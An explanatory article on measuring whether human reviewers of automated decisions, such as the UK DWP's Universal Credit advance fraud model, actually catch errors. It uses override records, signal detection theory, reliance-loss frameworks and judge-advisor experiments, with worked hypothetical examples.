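# Measuring whether human oversight of automated decisions is meaningful

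## What human review is meant to do and what its records show

Government departments, banks, hospitals and courts use software to make decisions that affect individuals, or to advise the officials who make them. In many of these settings, a person reviews the automated output, which may be a score, a recommendation, a decision or a draft, before it takes effect. This reviewer has the power to accept, change or reject the output. A decision to change or reject it is called an override.

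Lawmakers and organisations rely on human review, often as a condition for using the software. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for such oversight. He argued that most research shows people struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that the designers of many AI systems want to improve on human judgment, yet the same fallible humans then have to supervise the result. They also cite cases in which operators did catch a system's mistakes. Green gives another example, a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County whose staff overrode many errors of its screening tool. Because the findings are mixed, an organisation has to measure whether its own reviewers catch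 errors.

### A benefit advance in the United Kingdom

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a machine learning model that estimates, before any money is paid, how likely a request is to be fraudulent. If the model classes the request as high risk, an official reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. In the terms above, the "high risk" label is the automated output, which the official accepts by declining the advance or overrides by paying it.

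The official does not see the risk score or learn that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes a random sample of low-risk requests into the officials' work. These precautions make it harder for officials to follow the model blindly. More commonly, the reviewer sees the model's output before forming a view of the case.

The department's figures show how little such a system reveals about the quality of the review. In a December 2025 letter, DWP told members of Parliament that officials had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. That figure does not show how many of the requests were fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) counts a referral as correct when the official refuses payment. The official's decision is therefore both the check on the model and the measure of its accuracy, so if officials began to refuse honest claimants,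 the model's measured accuracy would rise. The department's headline comparison, which makes the model 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample, has the same weakness, because officials' decisions determine what counts as fraud in both groups.

The letter also acknowledged that DWP had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. DWP inferred the level from wider fraud statistics, and its estimate for 2024/25 ranged from zero to £60 million. DWP sent the Public Accounts Committee a later assessment of the model's effectiveness, dated 10 July 2026, with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

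### What makes oversight effective

People need to decide what review should achieve before they can measure whether it works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law require it. Effectiveness means the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" that arise from the system's operation.

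This definition judges oversight by its results. Sterz and colleagues instead require that a reviewer have enough control over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. An office can meet all of these conditions and still not know how many wrong decisions its reviewers stop. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" oversight as oversight that has a tangible good effect on outcomes. The two overlap heavily, and establishing either takes more than a record of who is assigned to review decisions.

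The word "reduced" also implies a comparison, and the natural one is with the same system running without the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which a reviewer can make that difference:

- Handover: the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection: the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
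- Synergy: the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves sound ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

Human reviewers of benefit decisions, loan applications and bail recommendations mostly need to detect errors. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists metrics proposed by the Dagstuhl participants, including the detection and overriding of erroneous outputs. Both metrics require someone to know which outputs were wrong.

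### Four outcomes and two entries in the record

A reviewer can accept or override an output that is either correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets out the usual terms for them in research on AI advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts a correct recommendation or rejects an incorrect one. Accepting an incorrect recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

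A case file normally records only whether the reviewer accepted or overrode the output. It doesn't record whether the output was wrong, which often nobody could have known. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives an example from American courts, where a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and then decides whether to release an arrested person or require cash bail. If the judge requires bail, no one can observe whether that person would have committed a crime after an unconditional release. A refused benefit advance raises the same problem, because there is no payment to track that could later show whether the request was honest.

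An example shows how much this missing information matters. Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. Two reviewers each check all 10,000. Because there are only two possible answers, an override always corrects a wrong output and always makes a correct one wrong.

| Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, overridden | 200 | 20 |
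| Wrong output, accepted | 300 | 480 |
| Correct output, overridden | 190 | 370 |
| Correct output, accepted | 9,310 | 9,130 |
| All overrides | 390 | 390 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 490 | 850 |

An auditor with access only to the ordinary record would see no difference between the two reviewers, since each has 390 overrides and 9,610 acceptances. Without any review, 500 decisions would have been wrong. Reviewer A leaves 490 wrong decisions, made up of 300 escaped errors (wrong outputs that the reviewer accepted) and 190 new mistakes, which is only ten fewer than with no review. Reviewer B leaves 850, which is 350 more than with no review.

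The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides, is 40 percent for A and 4 percent for B. The false override rate, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer overrides, is 2.0 percent for A and 3.9 percent for B. Reviewer B overrides wrong and correct outputs at almost the same rate. Overriding 390 cases at random would catch 19.5 errors on average, and B catches 20.

The override rate limits the number of wrong decisions only to a wide range. If x of the 390 overrides fall on wrong outputs, then 500 − x errors remain and reviewers change 390 − x correct outputs to wrong ones, for a total of 890 − 2x wrong decisions. Since x can be anything from 0 to 390, the total can be between 110 and 890. Calculating this range also requires knowing that the algorithm made 500 errors, which auditors seldom know in practice.

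Counting wrong decisions also treats them all as equally bad, whereas *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes severity in its definition. A wrongly refused benefit may leave a family without food money, while a wrongly paid one may cost the state money it can recover. If each escaped error does harm w and each spoiled correct output does harm v, Reviewer A changes the total harm by 190v − 200w compared with no review, and Reviewer B changes it by 370v − 20w. Review by A therefore reduces harm if an escaped error is more than 0.95 times as harmful as a spoiled correct output, but review by B does so only if it is more than 18.5 times as harmful.

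The example has a settled right answer, which real cases often lack. Many algorithms make predictions, and a sensible prediction can turn out false. *In Search of Verifiability* describes two hypothetical loan applications with identical contents, where the system predicts that both borrowers will repay. If one borrower then defaults and the other repays, a reviewer who accepted both predictions would, judged by outcome alone, have over-relied on the system in the first case and relied on it appropriately in the second. Anyone who measures oversight of predictions therefore has to decide whether "wrong" means that the prediction turned out false or that the evidence available at the time did not support it. This is less of a problem with a benefit rule or a document check, because the right answer usually follows from facts that existed when the reviewer decided.

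### Agreement and deference

Records show the same entry whether a reviewer accepts an output through justified agreement or deference. Justified agreement means accepting an output because the reviewer's own assessment of the case supports it. Deference means accepting it because the system produced it, without an assessment that could have led to a different answer. The distinction matters for the purpose of the check because, according to the EDPS, a decision process is in effect automated when a person accepts outputs primarily because they come from an automated system.

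Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to automated systems and scrutinise a case less than they otherwise would. Green describes two resulting errors, omission (failing to act because the system raised no alert) and commission (following incorrect advice despite evidence against it).

Under pressure from managers, reviewers may accept an automated decision without agreeing with it or deferring to it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office might have examined the file, disagreed with the category, and accepted it anyway. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare claimants'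 reported income with tax data and issued debt notices, many employees passed notices without proper review while management pressed for volume. In either system, a low override rate would look the same as careful agreement with an accurate algorithm.

Deferring to an automated system can be the right choice, at least if accuracy is all that matters. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a person who is right 60 percent of the time and a system that is right 99.999 percent of the time. When that person is unsure, following the system is clearly better. The paper therefore proposes judging reliance by whether the system could be expected to outperform the person, rather than by how each case came out. Deferring would also be more accurate in the 10,000 cases, where a reviewer who accepted everything unread would leave 500 wrong decisions, 350 fewer than Reviewer B. But that reviewer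 would catch no errors, so only the algorithm's accuracy would protect the people affected, whatever other protection they had been promised.

Knowing which outputs were wrong would distinguish Reviewer A from Reviewer B, but it would not fully distinguish agreement from deference. Reviewer A's catch rate of 40 percent could come from someone who examines every case and recognises two in five errors, or from someone who examines half the cases, recognises four in five of the errors among those, and accepts the other half without examining them. The counts for all four outcomes would be the same either way, but the remedies differ. A reviewer who examines every case needs better information or training, while one who examines only half probably needs more time.

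To tell them apart, one needs to know what the reviewer would have decided without the output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the person's own prediction from before they see the system's recommendation. Judging synergy requires the same information. Reviewer A and the algorithm together do slightly better than the algorithm alone, but whether they also do better than Reviewer A alone is unknown, because nobody asked A to decide without the output.

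Researchers and auditors have several ways to recover information that the case file leaves out. They can use signal detection theory to measure a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones separately from a general readiness to override. In experiments, they can record the reviewer's own judgment before showing the output. Researchers can also plant errors among the outputs that people review, as airport security services plant test threats among passengers' bags. Giving one case to several reviewers shows how far their judgments differ. Data from working systems include override rates, review times and interaction logs and, where software drafts documents, the edits people make and the errors they leave in. Causal methods estimate how many of an algorithm's errors review prevents. Any of these measures may change its meaning once managers turn it into a target, and regulators,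 courts and auditors have to decide which to accept as evidence.

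## Theory: telling wrong outputs from correct ones

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. Radar engineers and psychologists studying perception developed it in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers now also apply it to the review of automated decisions. A reviewer's catch rate depends both on how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and on how much evidence they want before overriding an output. Signal detection theory separates these two factors.

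### Evidence of error and the criterion

In human oversight, the signal is an error in the automated output. Suppose an official checks an automated decision to refuse a benefit. She compares the file with the output and forms an impression of how likely the output is to be wrong. The theory treats this impression as a single quantity, the evidence of error.

The evidence of error is noisy. Some wrong outputs look ordinary, some correct ones look odd, and the same official may read the same file differently when tired. Wrong outputs produce more evidence of error on average, but the ranges for wrong and correct outputs overlap. The official therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and overrides an output when the evidence exceeds it and otherwise accepts the output. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger,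 2019) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a lower, more "liberal" criterion raises both the catch rate and the false override rate, and a higher, more "conservative" one lowers both.

The most common version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for correct outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point halfway between the centres. Nobody can observe the evidence in a reviewer's head, but both quantities follow from the two rates:

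d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z converts a rate into the point on the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the distribution below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05.

Reviewer A's override rates in the 10,000 cases show why the formulas work. A overrides 2 percent of correct outputs, so A's cut-off must lie 2.05 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for correct outputs. A also overrides 40 percent of wrong outputs, so the same cut-off lies 0.25 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for wrong outputs. A's d′ is the distance between the two centres, 2.05 − 0.25 = 1.80. The point halfway between them is 0.90 above the lower centre, and c is the distance from that point up to the cut-off, 2.05 − 0.90 = 1.15.

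For Reviewer B, with rates of 4 and 3.9 percent, the same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.01 and a c of about 1.76. The two curves almost coincide, so B's overrides are no better than chance.

### Where the criterion should lie

For a reviewer with a given sensitivity, the best place for the criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard calculation, which needs only the probability of a signal, the sensitivity and the ratio of costs and benefits.

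Let p be the algorithm error rate and, as before, w the harm from an escaped error and v the harm from a spoiled correct output. Overriding is worthwhile when the expected harm of accepting is greater than the expected harm of overriding. By Bayes' rule, this happens when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (v / w)

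Under the equal-width assumption, the matching criterion is c = ln β / d′.

With an error rate of 5 percent and equal harms, β is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The best criterion for a reviewer with A's sensitivity is ln(19)/1.80 = 1.64. If an escaped error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled correct output, β falls to 1.9 and the best criterion to 0.36. The table shows the results of using each criterion on the 10,000 cases, with A's sensitivity held at 1.80.

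| | A as observed | Best for equal harms | Best if an escaped error is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | 1.15 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 23% | 71% |
| False override rate | 2.0% | 0.6% | 10.4% |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 490 | 438 | 1,139 |

If an escaped error and a spoiled correct output are equally harmful, A should override less than half as often. The catch rate would fall to 23 percent, and an auditor might suspect that A had stopped reading the files, but there would be 52 fewer wrong decisions. If an escaped error is ten times as harmful, the best policy leaves more wrong decisions than no review at all but roughly halves the harm. Counting each spoiled correct output as one unit of harm, the total falls from 5,000 units without review to about 2,460. A's actual criterion would be best if an escaped error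 were about 2.4 times as harmful as a spoiled correct output.

A cautious reviewer is therefore not necessarily a poor one. Reviewer B's criterion of 1.76 is close to the 1.64 that is best when both kinds of error are equally harmful, but B still leaves 850 wrong decisions uncorrected because B's sensitivity is zero. The formula also implies that less sensitive reviewers should be more cautious. With a d′ of 0.5 and equal harms, the best criterion is 5.9, which is so high that the reviewer would almost never override.

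The best criterion depends as much on how common errors are as on the harms. If the harms were equal and the algorithm were wrong in 20 percent of cases, the best criterion would be 0.77 instead of 1.64. Managers who want reviewers to set a sensible criterion must therefore tell them roughly how often the system fails.

The design of the software can also move the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares systems that recommend an answer with "hypothesis-driven" ones, which lay out evidence about the possible answers and leave the conclusion to the person. The hypothesis-driven systems kept people's thresholds close to those of people working without AI. According to the paper, evaluations usually measure accuracy and agreement with the system, neither of which reveals a shift in threshold.

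A shift towards the system's answer is not always a fault. The theory can also treat the signal as a fact about the case, such as fraud in a benefit claim, instead of an error in the output. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best policy for a person aided by such a system uses two criteria. The person should require less evidence of fraud when the system has raised an alert and more when it has not, because an alert from a system with any skill makes fraud more likely. A careful reviewer would therefore move somewhat towards the output, so an auditor cannot treat such movement as proof of deference.

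### Inaccurate outputs and unfair ones

The only errors in the 10,000 cases are wrong answers, but lawmakers often want reviewers to catch other problems too. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use "error" to cover both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and argue that oversight is effective only if people detect both reliably. They propose using signal detection theory to study what affects people's sensitivity and their readiness to report errors, including features of the task, the system and the person.

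An output is inaccurate if it differs from the right answer, so the four outcomes are straightforward to apply. For unfairness, Langer and colleagues point out that someone must first choose a standard, and the choice can reverse the score. For example, a hiring system might rank applicants lower if they have had a career break. An employer might hold that fairness means ranking people by years of recent experience, or that it forbids penalising people who left work to raise children. If a reviewer overrides forty of these rankings, the same decisions count as forty false overrides under the first standard and forty caught errors under the second.

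Researchers commonly distinguish two families of fairness standards. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) says that individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, while group fairness requires adequate parity between groups. It adds that no technical measure detects every kind of unfairness.

A reviewer can in principle catch a violation of individual fairness because it concerns particular people, but one file is seldom enough. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) notes that finding such violations requires comparing outcomes for similar cases, which people construct by hand or select with a learned measure of similarity. A reviewer who sees only a rejected applicant's file cannot make this comparison. Adding the file of an applicant with the same qualifications and a different outcome would give the reviewer more evidence of error,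 which might raise sensitivity even if the reviewer's skill stayed the same.

Group unfairness does not fit a case-by-case test. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and the system shortlists 300 men and 200 women. At the men's rate, it would have rejected 700 women instead of 800, but nothing identifies which rejections are the extra 100. Each rejection may be defensible on its own, so there is no set of "wrong outputs" from which to calculate a catch rate.

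An analyst could still detect the pattern in the totals. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness to a longer-term layer of oversight, which works on aggregate data over days or weeks. Signal detection theory could apply to that analyst's judgments if each month's decisions were treated as one case, with "unfair month" as the signal. The difficulty would be that a year of work yields only twelve trials.

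### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Signal detection theory measures whether the reviewer can tell that an output is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, instead measures whether reviewers can tell when the algorithm's judgment is better than their own. The paper starts from a contradiction in earlier research. People with an AI adviser often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow its advice too little. Yet in the same experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

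The framework resolves this by separating how often a person follows the algorithm from which cases they choose. It considers only cases in which the person's own judgment differs from the algorithm's, because elsewhere following and not following give the same answer. The reliance level is the share of those disagreements in which the final decision goes the algorithm's way. Four scores then matter:

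- The baseline is the score from always following the algorithm or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case, and follows whichever source is likelier to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of the same ideal decision-maker, forced to follow the algorithm exactly as often as the real person did.
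- The actual score is what the real person achieved.

The reliance loss is the score lost by following the algorithm too often or too rarely overall, measured as the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark. The discrimination loss is the score lost by following it in the wrong cases, measured as the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so a loss of 1 equals the entire possible gain from combining the two sources.

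In a hypothetical set of fifty yes-or-no cases, a reviewer and an algorithm disagree on every case. Thirty involve typed forms, where the algorithm is right in 24 and the reviewer in 6. Twenty involve handwritten forms, where the algorithm is right in 4 and the reviewer in 16. Always following the algorithm gives 28 right answers and always following the reviewer gives 22, so the baseline is 28. The ideal is to follow the algorithm on typed forms and the reviewer on handwritten ones, which gives 40. The possible gain is 12, and the appropriate reliance level is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent.

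Suppose three reviewers make these same first judgments but differ in when they follow the advice instead. Within each type of form, they cannot tell good advice from bad.

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D | Reviewer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the algorithm on typed forms | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Follows the algorithm on handwritten forms | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Reliance level | 60% | 80% | 80% |
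| Constrained benchmark | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| Right answers | 28 | 34 | 28 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Reviewer C follows the algorithm exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but does no better than if they accepted all its answers. Reviewer D relies on it too much but does better than C. A manager who looked only at reliance levels would correct D instead of C. C and E have the same score, and both need help recognising the cases that the algorithm handles badly, but E also needs to defer to it less often.

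Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, and the distinction especially changed the interpretation of one by Bansal and colleagues. In that experiment, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI. Explanations of the advice did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

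In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the participants too. Low scores there are therefore weak evidence about how people combine their judgment with a machine's. In the third experiment, on predicting re-arrest, people who made their own prediction first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

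These estimates depend on a benchmark that is hard to calculate. The ideal decision-maker needs to know how often the algorithm is right in cases like the present one, but when every file is different, there are no identical cases to count. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the recorded outcome of each unique case, so the shortfall attributed to real people includes the effect of uncertainty that nobody could have resolved. The lower bound groups similar cases. Their main results use the upper bound, though they report that the grouped version supports the same conclusions. The framework also covers only choices between two answers, and it cannot show whether a person misjudged the algorithm's chances of being right or their own.

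Signal detection theory can do without the first judgments that this framework requires. It needs only the overrides and the right answers.

### When the right answer is uncertain

Both approaches assume that someone knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions this assumption for human oversight under the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. In hiring, it is unclear whether they should apply the system provider's idea of fairness or a different one, and the accepted standard may change over time. The paper concludes that this makes it much harder to establish whether automation bias influenced a decision, and that expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof for now.

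Some outputs are also partly wrong. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) lets a case count partly towards several outcomes. If experts rate an output as 0.7 wrong and the reviewer rejects it outright, the override counts as 0.7 of a catch and 0.3 of a false override. This suits a draft letter with one misleading paragraph. It doesn't help where experts disagree about what would make the letter wrong, because the method still needs someone to rate how wrong it is.

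### Unstable reviewers and small samples

The formulas describe a reviewer whose sensitivity and criterion stay constant. If A reads only half the cases and accepts the rest, A's catch rate on the half A reads is 80 percent and the false override rate is 4 percent, which gives a d′ of 2.59. The overall d′ of 1.80 describes neither half and would mislead a manager who took it as a measure of A's skill.

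Pooling several reviewers causes a similar problem. If two reviewers each have a d′ of 1.80 but criteria of 0 and 2, their combined rates give a d′ of only 1.26. An office that wants to measure its staff's ability should calculate d′ for each person before averaging.

That leaves fewer cases per person, and small samples make d′ imprecise. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 known errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 19 to 64 percent. Even with the false override rate fixed at 2 percent, d′ could be from 1.2 to 2.4. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes d′ infinite, so researchers adjust such rates. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. By this rule, if two reviewers have equal catch rates, one with no false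 overrides in 200 correct outputs gets a d′ about 0.85 higher than one with none in 20, mostly because the test was longer.

### Unequal spread: evidence from baggage screening

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger showed that assuming equally wide curves can reverse a conclusion. They gave 31 professional airport screeners 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. Half of these items were familiar from training and half were new. The screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint for two blocks of images, but for the other two they were told to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless.

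This instruction was meant to change the screeners' criterion without changing their ability to see weapons. Ten screeners hardly changed their rejection rate, so Sterchi and colleagues analysed the other 21.

| | Familiar items, normal | Familiar items, liberal | New items, normal | New items, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| False alarm rate | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
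| d′ | 2.25 | 2.01 | 1.63 | 1.27 |
| d_a (slope 0.6) | 2.03 | 2.08 | 1.28 | 1.19 |

According to d′, the screeners became significantly worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. That is hard to believe, because they took longer over each image, which should have helped, and eye-tracking found no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item. A′, an older alternative that estimates performance from the same two rates without an explicit model of the evidence, also fell.

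The likely cause is that prohibited items vary. A gun seen from the side is obvious and a dismantled bomb is not, so the evidence from dangerous bags spreads more widely than the evidence from harmless ones. The measure d_a allows for this:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from dangerous ones. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. With s set to 0.6, a value earlier experiments had suggested, d_a did not change significantly between the two instructions.

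A second experiment estimated s directly. The researchers asked 124 screeners to rate their confidence in each answer and treated every confidence level as a separate criterion. This gave nine pairs of hit and false alarm rates per person, enough to trace how one rate changes with the other. The average slope was 0.54.

Algorithmic errors probably vary in the same way, from a misread date of birth to a subtle mistake about household income. If s were 0.5 for Reviewer A, d′ would poorly predict what A could achieve with a lower criterion. If A's manager accepted a false override rate of 10 percent to catch more errors, the equal-width model would predict a catch rate of 70 percent. With s at 0.5, the rate would be 55 percent, or about 75 fewer errors caught among the 500. A's measured d′ would also fall from 1.80 to 1.41, and the manager might wrongly conclude that A had become careless.

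An auditor also cannot just replace d′ with d_a at a slope of 0.5. For Reviewer B this gives −1.1, which would mean B does far worse than guessing, although B's overrides are random. Sterchi and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest that the slope probably moves towards 1 as sensitivity falls.

They advise starting with the two rates. If one reviewer catches more errors and makes fewer false overrides than another, that reviewer is better at detection, and no model is needed to show it. A model is needed when one reviewer catches more errors but also makes more false overrides. Analysts can then calculate d_a with slopes of 0.5 and 1 and check whether the conclusion holds for both. Alternatively, they can collect confidence ratings and estimate the area under the curve that relates the two rates. This avoids assuming the curve's shape, but it takes many trials and assumes that the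 ratings reflect what people would do under a different criterion.

The range of 0.5 to 1 comes from X-ray images of cabin baggage, and Sterchi and colleagues caution against applying their findings to other inspection tasks. An office that reviews loan or benefit decisions would have to estimate its own slope, for instance by asking reviewers to record their confidence each time they accept or override a case with a known answer.

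## Experiments that record the reviewer's own judgment first

The catch rate and d′ measure what reviewers do after seeing an automated output, not what they would have decided without it. Psychologists who study how people take advice find out what people would have decided on their own by asking for an answer before showing them the advice.

They call this arrangement the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who decides, and the "advisor" is the person or machine that makes a recommendation. It has three steps:

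1. The judge studies the case without the advice and records an answer, the first judgment.
2. The researcher shows the advice.
3. The judge gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

Suppose a benefits official reads a claim and records that she would refuse it. She then sees that the system's output is also "refuse" and confirms it. Her acceptance isn't evidence of deference, because she had already reached the same decision, but it doesn't show that she would have resisted a wrong output either. On the next claim she records "pay", sees that the output is "refuse", and changes her answer. Either the output or the second look it prompted changed her decision. An ordinary case file would record both as accepted refusals. Only cases where the first judgment and the output differ can show how far the output moves people, so most of the measures below rely on them.

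### Movement towards a number

When the answer is a number, such as a risk score or a sum of money, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

If a reviewer first rates an applicant's risk at 40, then sees a score of 60 and changes the rating to 55, the rating has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the score, which gives the score a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the score and 1 if the reviewer adopts it.

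If the first judgment was already 60, the formula divides by zero and the case drops out. If it was close to 60, small revisions can produce extreme weights. A reviewer who starts at 59 gets a weight of 3 by ending at 62, or −2 by ending at 57. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) follows the usual practice of setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. This stops a few extreme weights from dominating the average, but it also hides when reviewers overshot the advice or moved away from it.

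In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for the others. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic-attraction result, the researchers on average expected the opposite, which is a reason to measure deference instead of relying on expert intuition.

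A higher weight is not necessarily a worse one. If the errors of the person and the advice are independent and neither is biased, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

V(person) / [V(person) + V(advice)]

where V is the variance of each one's errors. When both are equally accurate the best weight is 0.5, which is also the benchmark that Logg and colleagues cite for advice from one randomly chosen person. If the advice's typical error is half the person's, the best weight rises to 0.8. The advice in the photograph experiment averaged 415 guesses and was one pound off the true weight, so both groups gave it too little weight, and the people who believed in an algorithm came closer to the truth. An auditor who read a high weight as poor oversight would have ranked the two groups the wrong way round. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who make forecasts regularly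 gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The average can also mislead by hiding how much people differ. A mean of 0.45 could result from everyone moving a little less than halfway toward the advice, or from 45 percent adopting it outright and the rest ignoring it. The standard deviation in the algorithm group was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, so participants differed a great deal.

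### Switching between two answers

When a decision has only two options, such as whether to pay or refuse, an official cannot move part of the way towards the output, so researchers count cases instead. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer. The agreement fraction is roughly one minus the override rate and has the same weakness, because it includes cases in which the person already agreed with the advice.

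Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced a pair of measures that do:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and correct advice in which the person changes to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first judgment and wrong advice in which the person keeps the correct answer.

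With more than two options, a person can also switch from a wrong first answer to another wrong one. This is not a success under the first measure, which requires the final answer to be right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the case-by-case formulas that show this.

Take a hypothetical Reviewer F, who records a first judgment on 200 yes-or-no claims before seeing each output.

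| First judgment | Output | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 130 | Correct in all 130 |
| Wrong | Correct | 40 | Switches in 36, keeps the wrong answer in 4 |
| Correct | Wrong | 20 | Switches in 15, keeps the correct answer in 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

F's relative AI reliance is 36/40, or 0.90, and F's relative self-reliance is 5/20, or 0.25. The agreement fraction is 191/200 and the switch fraction is 51/60. F ends with 171 correct decisions, compared with 170 for the system alone and 150 for F alone.

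Adding the two measures gives a quick check on whether F switches in the right cases. Someone who switched at random in 85 percent of disagreements would score about 0.85 and 0.15, which add up to 1, and any other rate of random switching would give the same total. F's total is 1.15, only slightly better than chance. The framework of Guo and colleagues makes a similar distinction by separating the accuracy lost from relying too much from the accuracy lost by relying in the wrong cases.

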